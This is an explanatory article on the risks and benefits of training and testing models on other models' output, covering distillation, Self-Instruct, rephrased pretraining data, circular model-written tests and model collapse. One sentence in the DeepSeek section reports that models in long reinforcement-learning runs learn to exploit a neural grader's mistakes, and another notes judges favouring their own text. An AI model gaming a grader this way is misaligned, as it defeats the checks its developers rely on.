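# Risks of training and evaluating models on synthetic data from other models

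## How models come to be trained and tested on other models' output

In machine learning, synthetic data means examples produced by a trained model, called the generator, such as text from a language model or X-ray images from an image model. Developers use synthetic data to train new models and, increasingly, to test them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard component of training large language models. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which it released in September and October 2026.

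Developers turn to synthetic data mainly because real data is scarce. The supply of usable web text no longer grows as fast as demand, and images of rare diseases have always been scarce. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition in reading chest X-rays, puts the number of distinct radiological findings at more than 4,500, but its dataset has labels for only 45. Even some labelled findings are very rare. A public dataset tabulated in *GazeLT* (2025) has 7 images of pneumomediastinum, air that has leaked into the space between the lungs, and 45,439 images with no finding. A hospital that wants a classifier to recognise pneumomediastinum therefore has an obvious reason to produce more images with a generative model.

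### What a generator learns

The chest X-rays that a group of hospitals might take follow a probability distribution, p, which assigns a probability to each possible image. Nobody can write p down, and a developer has only a finite sample from it. Training adjusts an image generator until its own distribution, q, resembles that sample. Each generated X-ray is a random draw from q. A language model works in smaller steps. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, draws one, and repeats.

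*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why q differs from p. First, the sample is finite, so rare cases may be missing or appear in the wrong proportion. Second, the model may be unable to represent p. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will put probability in the valley between them, however much data there is. Third, the training procedure is imperfect, so it may miss the best q that the model could represent. As a result, a generator may give no probability to things that happen and some probability to things that never do. The damage tends to be worst in the tail, the rare part of the distribution. A blind spot is a kind of case that a generator never produces or always gets wrong.

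*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) splits the error of an estimate made from generated data into sampling error, which shrinks as more samples are drawn, and error from the generator itself, which does not. If a generator has learned about pneumomediastinum from only seven images, a million generated images still depend on those seven.

### How generated data gets into training

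In the most familiar case, developers ask a language model to write training text. To turn a raw language model into an assistant, developers train it on instructions paired with good answers. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so developers have another model write them, a practice that the Self-Instruct method of 2022 helped to spread. Large collections of instructions now routinely mix human and machine writing, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026), and in many pipelines models both propose the examples and assess them. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of small models trained only on generated text, almost 80 billion tokens that the developers' pipeline produced from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

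A closely related route is distillation, or training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name. In that paper, the student matches the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The probabilities of wrong answers carry information, since a picture of a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained only on the correct labels and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's probabilities, compared with 67 for the larger network itself. The researchers also removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned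 what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

A student language model can be trained to match a teacher's next-token probabilities or to predict text the teacher has written. The first method minimises −Σ t(a) log s(a), where t(a) and s(a) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for next token a. The sum is over all tokens and is smallest when s equals t. The second method minimises −log s(y) for each token y sampled from the teacher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls these soft and hard distillation, and notes that many commercial models do not expose the probabilities that soft distillation needs. The difference matters for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand is included in every soft target with that small weight, but appears in sampled text only about once in ten thousand draws.

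Hard distillation requires only access to a model's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. The practice is legal and common, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers a newer variant, in which the student model writes the text and the teacher model guides it along the way, so that the student gets correction where it goes wrong.

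Developers also have models rewrite existing text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes this from writing from scratch because the facts come from a web page and the model changes only their form. A prompt may ask the model to turn the page into a list of questions and answers, a step-by-step tutorial, a table or a mathematical word problem. The makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens, and Niklaus and colleagues have released an open collection of 486 billion.

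In medicine, synthetic data usually consists of images generated to specification. The chest X-ray generator in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) takes a description of the finding and the patient's sex, age and race or ethnicity, and an automatic check discards images that do not match. In the competition that Lin and colleagues ran, one team used generators to make 100 new X-rays for each rare disease. Its prompts named several abnormalities at once because real patients often have more than one.

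Some generated data enters training sets unintentionally, because people post chatbot text online and companies collect it along with other web pages. Developers cannot simply remove it, because there is no dependable way to tell it from human writing, as Communications of the ACM reports. People do filter out some of the nonsense before they post.

### How it gets into testing

A test needs inputs, correct answers (labels) and, when responses are free text, grading. A model can provide any of these. A test set is synthetic if a model produced its inputs, its labels or both.

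Generated inputs have advantages besides low cost. Public test questions leak into the web text on which models train, so a model may score well from memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes new, single-use questions as a way to avoid this. In medical imaging, generated inputs let researchers vary one attribute of a patient at a time. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) generates chest CT scans from a prompt that states age, sex and diagnosis, and uses them to detect and reduce bias in classifiers. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) audits classifiers with generated X-rays, but also sets aside 28,174 real ones that were not used to train the generator or the classifiers.

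Generated labels are answers that a machine assigns to real inputs. Radiology has long had reasons to automate labeling, since experts' time is scarce. In the 2024 CXR-LT competition, software labeled 78,946 test images using the hospitals' reports, while human annotators read 406 reports to produce a smaller, cleaner test set. The next edition, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), kept automatic labels for the 142,928 training images but used radiologists' labels for every test set.

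A model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, usually against written criteria. Judges are cheaper and faster than people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, and other work in which judges favoured their own text. Anthropic uses a model judge to check political even-handedness. Claude answers 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. In some of Anthropic's other tests, a model also plays the user.

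### Three failures

Discussions of synthetic data often run together three things that can go wrong. Pneumomediastinum shows how they differ.

The first risk is that a model copies errors from another model's output, which can happen with only one generator and one round of training. For example, a hospital uses a generator to produce a thousand X-rays of pneumomediastinum. The generator's training data included only seven examples of the condition, so its images look more like pneumothorax (air around the lung), which is about two hundred times as common in the same dataset. Every image is still labeled "pneumomediastinum", and a classifier trained on them learns the wrong appearance for the condition.

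*Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025) cites research on image generators whose quality drops sharply for classes with few training examples. Generators can also fail on common findings. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists often could not find the lung opacity that the prompt had asked for. This was partly due to low resolution, because they also did badly on real images in that format, but they did worse on the generated ones. A similar problem occurs in text when a teacher model's false statement goes into the student's training set unchecked.

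Variety can be lost over generations even if the generators draw every image well. Suppose a generator learns the proportions of its training set perfectly. That set holds 68,000 X-rays, 7 of them with pneumomediastinum. The generator makes 68,000 new ones, and the next generator trains on those alone. On average the new set will also hold 7 cases, but by chance it may hold 4 or 10, and the next generator learns that proportion instead. The count drifts in this way until it reaches zero, where it stays because later generators have no example to learn from. The probability that the finding has vanished by chance alone is about 0.1% after one generation, 11% after five, 30% after ten, and slightly more than 50% after twenty. Smaller batches speed this up. With 10,000 images per generation, the first round loses the finding more than a third of the time.

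Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of decline model collapse. In their definition, successive generations of models train on data that earlier models have polluted, lose the tails of the original distribution first, and end with a distribution that bears little resemblance to it. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the paper, told Communications of the ACM that collapse requires many steps, each of which depends on the output of the one before, so adding generated scans once to a set of real ones does not qualify. Other researchers use the term more loosely, which causes some of the disagreement over whether collapse is a real danger.

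The last failure, a test with the same blind spots as the model, hides the model's existing flaws but doesn't add to them. Suppose the generator that confuses pneumomediastinum with pneumothorax also supplies the test images. The classifier learned from the same mistaken images, so it gets them all right, and the hospital discovers the problem only when real patients arrive. The result is much the same if the generator never produces images of pneumomediastinum, because the test then can't reveal that the classifier hasn't learned to recognize it.

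Labels taken from a model's output can also hide what the model misses. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) examined systems that write reports on chest CT scans. Two of them never mentioned pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), though 112 of the scans showed it. A test that used those reports as the correct answers would label all 112 scans as free of effusion and give full credit to a classifier that missed every one. Tests for language models can have similar problems. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) warns of circularity when the model that writes the test data and the model that scores it share a design or training data. *SHELF* (2026) cites an experiment in which model-written reading tests met the guidelines for valid questions but were easier for models than the human-written originals.

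We can learn little about one of these failures from evidence about another. Even if a proof shows that variety survives as long as developers keep their real data, the student model may have learned a wrong picture of pneumomediastinum from the start. A good score on a generated test cannot rule out either that error or a loss of variety.

### Three views

Some researchers hold that generated data makes models better overall, because a good generator can supply clean examples in whatever quantity and variety a developer needs. Others hold that it makes them worse, because each model passes on its mistakes and loses some of the rare cases. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out a third view, that the outcome depends on whether the generator adds information about the target population (the real cases on which people will use the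 finished model) that the existing training data lacks, and on whether anyone has real cases from that population to check the result against.

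## The case that generated data makes models better

Besides being scarce and costly, real data is often private, and its mix of topics depends on what people happened to record. For *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, had a language model classify 10,000 web documents. The model labeled less than 2.7% of them as conversation, although most people use language models by chatting with them. A developer who generates data can choose the mix by topic, difficulty or patient group, and some medical imaging groups report better classifiers as a result.

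### Instructions that a model wrote for itself

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions using almost only its own output. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could continue a text but rarely did what a user asked. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. Their program started with this pool and repeated four steps.

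1. It shows GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3 adds new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction calls for a choice among a few fixed labels or for free text.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and an answer. For labelling tasks it writes the answer first, because otherwise the inputs were too much alike. For a task on spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
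4. The program discards any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool. It measures similarity with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and the cutoff is 0.7. It also removes examples with obvious faults, such as an answer that repeats the input. The rest join the pool.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further). They tested it on 119 unfamiliar tasks from an existing human-written collection, using ROUGE-L to compare its answers with the correct ones. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-labelled examples and private user data, scored 40.8. When people rated answers to 252 newly written instructions, the fine-tuned model came within 5% of InstructGPT.

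Yet much of the training data was wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Just 54% of the examples were right in every part.

The faulty examples probably still helped because GPT-3 mainly needed to learn to answer instructions. Before the extra training, it usually responded with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. An example that names the wrong capital city still shows the model that it should give a short answer and then stop. Wang and colleagues noted that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct. They also found that human ratings almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions, which is consistent with the model learning how to respond rather than learning facts. The errors still hurt performance, however.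 When a stronger version of InstructGPT rewrote all the answers, the model trained on them did 10% better.

Alpaca, an early chatbot, used this stronger-teacher approach. Its developers generated instructions with the Self-Instruct method but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

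### Averaging out wrong labels

When labels contain random mistakes, a student can also end up more accurate than a model trained on those labels, even if its teacher learned from them too. Suppose a hospital has 101 nearly identical X-rays of healthy lungs, and a clerk had a 40% chance of mislabelling each one. A classifier that cannot tell the images apart will give them all the majority label, which has about a 98% chance of being correct. A student that learns from the classifier's labels is therefore usually trained on far fewer mistakes than the clerk made.

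Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved a version of this for two classes. Each training example is a list of d numbers, xᵢ, with a label ŷᵢ of +1 or −1 that is wrong with probability p. The teacher labels a new example x by the sign of

(1/n) Σ ŷᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩,

where n is the number of training examples and ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ is large when xᵢ and x are similar. In effect, the training examples vote, and those most like x have the most influence. The student uses the same formula with the teacher's labels in place of the given ones.

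The proof shows that the student is more accurate than the teacher when p is close enough to one half and n is roughly between d/(1−2p)² and d²/(1−2p)², up to a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, the teacher's labels are no better than the ones it learned from. The benefit grows with the noise and with the distance between the classes. Retraining did not improve accuracy in a simulation where the classes were close together.

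The researchers also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted the labels, a technique for protecting privacy, until only 57% were correct. A network trained on these labels labelled 82% of the same photographs correctly. When its label matched the given one, that label was correct 93% of the time. Accuracy on new photographs was 79.1% for the original network and 81.3% after retraining on all of its own labels. Retraining only on the labels that matched raised accuracy to 83.3%, even though it discarded almost half the data.

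A teacher model's probabilities can be better training targets than recorded labels. Suppose that 70% of patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia. Each recorded label is 1 or 0, so its squared distance from the true probability of 0.7 averages 0.21. A teacher that always gives 0.6 is never exactly right, but its squared error is only 0.01. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work on this trade-off. That work implies that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one that gets the most answers right.

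When labels are bad enough, training against them can even help. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, weighted the student's mismatch with the teacher by ξ and its mismatch with the given labels by 1 − ξ. With 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, a ξ above 1 worked best on several datasets. A ξ above 1 makes the weight on the given labels negative, so training pushes the student away from them.

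Averaging removes only mistakes that vary among similar examples. If every radiologist at a hospital misreads the same sign, the teacher learns the misreading and passes it on. Retraining a model on its own probabilities too many times also lowers its accuracy. Jeong and Chung (2024) analysed this in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*. The first few rounds average labels within clusters of similar examples, which mostly belong to one class, but further rounds blur the differences between clusters.

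### Mixing rewritten text with web text

Most of a language model's training data is used in pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. Microsoft's phi models made generated textbooks popular for this stage in 2023. The phi models outperformed models up to ten times their size, according to *BeyondWeb*, but they differed from those models in much more than their data. To isolate the effect of the data, newer studies train otherwise identical models on different data mixtures.

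In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens. Their generator produced three kinds of text: web pages rephrased as polished prose, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from keywords. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting new text from a wide range of sources.

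With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone brought no such speedup, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text. In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. For textbooks, the best share in the smaller runs was often below 5%.

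The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so part of the gain may have come from cleaning it. DatologyAI's headline result has a similar weakness. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% generated and 60% web text averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on web text alone. It needed 23 billion tokens to pass the score that the web-only model reached after 180 billion. But DatologyAI had its generator rewrite pages selected for quality, while the web-only model trained on a lightly filtered collection.

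A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* gives a fairer comparison. Models trained on two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5%. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of real text without repetition scored 46.2%, as did models trained on data in which half the tokens were a generator's continuations of web documents. Summaries of web pages did slightly better, at 46.7%, and DatologyAI's varied rewrites reached 50.4%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what a developer asks the generator to write. A more conversational style explains little of the gain, since raising the share of real conversation to half improved scores by only 0.9 points. The generators had also learned from far more than 20 billion tokens, so they may have added knowledge that the web text in the experiment lacked.

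Niklaus and colleagues compared many more ways of rewriting. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The model trained on the best web collection scored 13.77. Most of the older prompts, such as one asking for the style of Wikipedia, did no better, but four teaching formats beat that score when their output was mixed with web text.

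| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers (FAQ) | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The web half of these mixtures came from a collection that scored only 11.82 by itself. Replacing half of that collection with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 12.99, so rewriting can add to the supply of usable text.

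The gains were uneven, however. In the best setup, text rewritten as tables raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points but lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues caution that data may do well partly because its format resembles the benchmarks. This may also explain why they found the best share of generated text was 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues found. Niklaus's team tested models with questions, whereas Kang's team measured how well models predicted ordinary text. The two teams also used different generators, prompts and web collections, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

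Kang and Niklaus both found that rephrasing does not need a very large generator. In Kang's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion parameters. Niklaus's team saw little benefit beyond 1 billion.

Variety in the training text mattered more than consistent formatting. Niklaus's team examined 1,000 mathematical word problems generated by Alibaba's Qwen 3. All of them followed the required format, but 115 began with the same words. SmolLM2, a small model, gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared only three times. Models trained on SmolLM2's text did better than those trained on Qwen 3's, so faulty examples were still useful, as they were in Self-Instruct.

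Major developers have adopted the method. According to *BeyondWeb*, by August 2025 the makers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had reported substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it. The Claude models of autumn 2026 also trained partly on other models' output. These disclosures show that developers think generated data is worth its cost, but measuring how much it helped would require comparing each model with a second copy trained without it.

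### Learning to reason from a larger model

Some of the clearest gains come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program compared the final answers with known solutions, or ran the code against tests, and rewarded the attempts that passed. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the grader because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

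R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, using some more readable examples and further training. It then used R1 as a teacher for smaller models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1 generated long solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the smaller models on only the correct ones. These models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Those based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were trained on about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

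DeepSeek compared one of these students with a similar model trained only by reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the student and 58.45 for the other model. The French company Mistral found a much smaller difference in its own experiment, 60.71 against 58.91. By 2025 DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba were using distillation for the smaller models in their reasoning families.

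The scoring formula in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning helps explain the advantage. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average of all 16 rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If a small model fails every time, all the rewards are equal, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. A small model trained on a teacher's solution can learn from a success it would rarely or never have produced alone.

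Reinforcement learning becomes useful again once a model can solve some problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone. Another developer applied reinforcement learning to a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it scored 79.7%, almost equal to R1's 79.8%.

### What the case assumes

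The case for generated data depends on the generator being good enough for the task. Rephrasing doesn't require a very capable model, although Niklaus's team found one with 270 million parameters too weak. Writing from scratch requires a better one because the generator must supply the facts, and in Kang's experiments, generated textbooks were worse training data than rephrased pages. Wang and colleagues expected Self-Instruct to help most with common tasks, since language models are weaker on rare ones.

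Developers also need a useful way to select examples. The Self-Instruct filter could catch repetition but not false statements, which is one reason so many faulty examples got through. The methods that improved accuracy used information from outside the generator. Das and colleagues compared the network's labels with the given ones, and DeepSeek used known solutions and test programs. DeepSeek's check covered only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could pass. A generated X-ray of a rare disease may have no answer to check it against.

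Finally, someone must measure the result on real data. Das's team used 5,000 correctly labelled photographs to decide when to stop training. Kang's team had to test its mixtures on text the generator had not written to discover that a mixture with one-third generated textbooks could help, while one with two-thirds did harm.

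## The case that generated data makes models worse

Most of the evidence that generated data helps comes from a single round, in which one student learns from one generator's examples. But a student's output can also end up online or in a shared dataset and train the next model, whose output trains another. In May 2023, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *The Curse of Recursion* that models in such a chain forget what real data looks like. They first called this "model dementia", but renamed it "model collapse" after readers objected that the name made light of an illness. Nature published a revised version of the paper in July 2024. By then, two other groups had reported related results, one on image generators and one on how models improve with more data.

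### How errors build up

A generator's distribution differs from the real one because its training sample is finite, it may be unable to represent the data, and its training is imperfect. In the Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues explain how each of these errors behaves over many generations.

They consider finite sampling the main cause. Each generation learns from a new random sample, so each has a new chance to lose something.

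A model that is too simple does less lasting harm by itself. For example, a single bell curve is a poor fit for data with two humps. But its output has only one hump, so the next model can fit that output without adding more error of this kind.

Imperfect training can degrade a model in every generation, even with unlimited data. The supplement to the Nature paper analyses a training method that favours simple, smooth distributions. Each generation smooths the previous one's output a little more, until only the broadest features of the original distribution are left. Jeong and Chung described a similar blurring in classifiers retrained too many times on their own probabilities.

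More powerful models do not reliably solve this problem. They can fit the data more closely, but they can also fit noise in it and assign high probability to things that never occur. Those things then appear in the next model's training data, and it learns them as if they were real.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, where rare cases lie. An X-ray generator at this stage might still produce convincing images of common findings, so a test of average image quality could miss the problem. In late collapse, the model's distribution has little in common with the original and usually has much less variance, so the generator's images would all look nearly the same.

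### A lost category cannot come back

Suppose a category has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect generator draws 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them belongs to the category is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover the category, as in the earlier example of pneumomediastinum.

Losing one such category would hardly matter, but many can be lost. Suppose 100 of them together make up a tenth of the distribution. On average, about 37 disappear in the first round and 84 within ten rounds. The remaining categories still make up a tenth of the output on average, because they become more common as the others disappear, so measuring only the total share of rare cases would not reveal the loss.

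If the process continues long enough, only one category remains. Each category's probability of being the one that remains equals its original share.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how long this takes. If a word appears λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, while a word that appears once has about a 2% chance. Finite sampling is therefore much more likely to eliminate rare words than common ones.

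### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as height. Suppose that a model learns a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) from M samples, draws M new samples from it, and passes them to the next model. The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. That mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M on average. After n generations, the expected variance is

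(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

times the original. With M = 100 and n = 100, about 37% is left.

The standard correction is to divide the sum of squared distances by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance at its original value in every generation. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance itself still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. The correction makes each factor equal 1 on average, but the product of many factors can still shrink towards zero. Suppose each factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. One of each, in either order, leaves 0.75 of the variance. Over many generations, the variance shrinks towards zero in almost every chain, but it grows so large in a few that the average across chains stays at its starting value.

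With 100 samples per generation, the factors are much closer to 1, but the variance still tends to shrink. After 100 generations, it has fallen in about three chains out of four, and the median chain has 36% of the original variance. After 1,000 generations, the median chain has less than 0.01%.

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each model inherits the previous model's error in the mean and adds its own. The final model may therefore produce nearly identical outputs that are far from the original average. Shumailov and colleagues calculate that the expected error grows without limit unless the number of samples drawn in each generation increases faster than linearly, perhaps with the square of the number of generations so far.

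Narrowing is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of generations narrowing takes is roughly proportional to the sample size, so a chain that draws a million samples per generation would need on the order of a million generations. If finite sampling were the only problem, large developers could ignore it. But in experiments with real generators, the damage appeared in fewer than ten generations.

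### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of real Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens.

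For each block of 64 tokens in the training text, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation, perplexity stayed in the low 40s or below, a loss they describe as minor. The comparison is not exact, because in the second experiment they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Even the worst models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

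Over successive generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as one would expect if the tails of the distribution were disappearing. But later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, because they had learned their predecessors' mistakes. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with more architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

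This kind of repetition is a common fault in language models, so the researchers tested whether it was the cause. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity doubled.

The experiment is only partial evidence for the theory. Fine-tuning keeps each model close to one already trained on a lot of human text, and the 2023 preprint describes the language results as only early signs of collapse. The models also generated text with beam search, which searches for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search itself avoids rare text, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from finite sampling.

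Shumailov and colleagues also found collapse in simpler models trained from scratch. One was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a short list of numbers and learns to generate images from such lists. Over nine generations, the extreme values disappeared and the model's output moved towards an average image.

### Image generators that favour typical pictures

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image generators from scratch in every generation. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, an allusion to mad cow disease. They measured quality by precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) and variety by recall (the share of real images that the generator's output covers).

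Researchers trained a StyleGAN2 image generator on 70,000 photographs of faces, had it produce 70,000 new faces, trained the next generator on those alone, and repeated the process. Precision and recall both fell within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the images also became stronger with each generation. The researchers suspect that it comes from the network's design, in which case a larger sample would not remove it.

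They then studied a setting that many developers use to get better-looking images by making a generator favour its most typical outputs. They describe its strength with a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the generator samples from everything it has learned, and lower values keep it closer to typical images. For a bell curve, each generation multiplies the variance by λ, on top of any loss from finite sampling. With λ = 0.7, only 17% of the variance is left after five generations, however large the samples are.

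In the face experiment, setting λ to 0.7 improved precision but made recall fall faster. A diffusion model trained on handwritten digits showed the same trade-off. With λ = 1, its digits were illegible by the tenth generation, while with λ = 0.8 they remained legible but the model drew almost the same ten digits every time. Choosing the best-looking images preserves quality but reduces variety, and someone who looks at the images one at a time may not notice the loss.

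Alemohammad and colleagues also tested whether keeping real data prevents the decline. In one experiment they kept all 70,000 real faces and added 70,000 generated faces in each generation, so the sixth model's training data included 350,000 generated faces. Quality and variety still fell, but more slowly. They concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, although researchers who later studied accumulating data dispute this.

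Adding new real data in every generation had a stronger effect. The error then levelled off at a value that depended on the mixture of real and generated data but not on the quality of the first model. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of generated data even improved the result, because it carried information from real samples that earlier models had seen, but too much made the result worse. When λ was below 1, the amount of generated data that could be used without harm stopped growing as the amount of real data increased.

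### Why more generated data stops helping

Language models usually improve predictably as developers add training data, a pattern known as a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that generated data breaks this pattern.

Their simplest model treats knowledge as a list of separate items, from the most common to the rarest. The probability of item i is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1, so there are a few common items and a very long tail. A student answers correctly only if the item appeared in its training data. Suppose that the student trains on T generated examples, and that the generator never produces anything rarer than item k. Apart from constant factors, its error on real cases is

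T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The T term shrinks as the student trains on more examples. The k term is the probability of the items that the generator never produces, so training on more of the generator's output cannot reduce it.

Developers often cut off the tail on purpose. With top-p sampling, for example, a language model samples only from the most likely tokens that together account for a set share of the probability, such as 90%. But a generator trained on a finite dataset has a cut-off even without such sampling. If β is 1.5 and the generator was trained on a million real examples, the items missing from its training data make up about 1% of real cases. A student trained on a billion of the generator's outputs will still fail on that 1%, whereas a billion real examples would reduce the error to about 0.1%. If the student then becomes a generator, it misses more items, and the losses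 add up over generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. They divided Wikipedia text into about 2.2 million passages of 128 tokens, gave the model the first 96 tokens of each, and had it write the last 32. They then fine-tuned the next model on those endings. The first set of generated endings was still useful, though less so than real text. The second set was much less useful, and adding more of it helped little.

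They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The model learned new divisors in sudden bursts when trained on correct answers, but never learned some of them when trained on another model's answers. A smooth average error can therefore hide the complete loss of particular abilities.

Mixing in 2% real text greatly reduced the damage to Llama 2. According to the theory, a small share helps because the student's error stays level for a while and then falls again, at the rate it would if only the real examples counted. With 2% real data, the student therefore needs fifty times as many examples in total to reach the same error as it would with real data alone.

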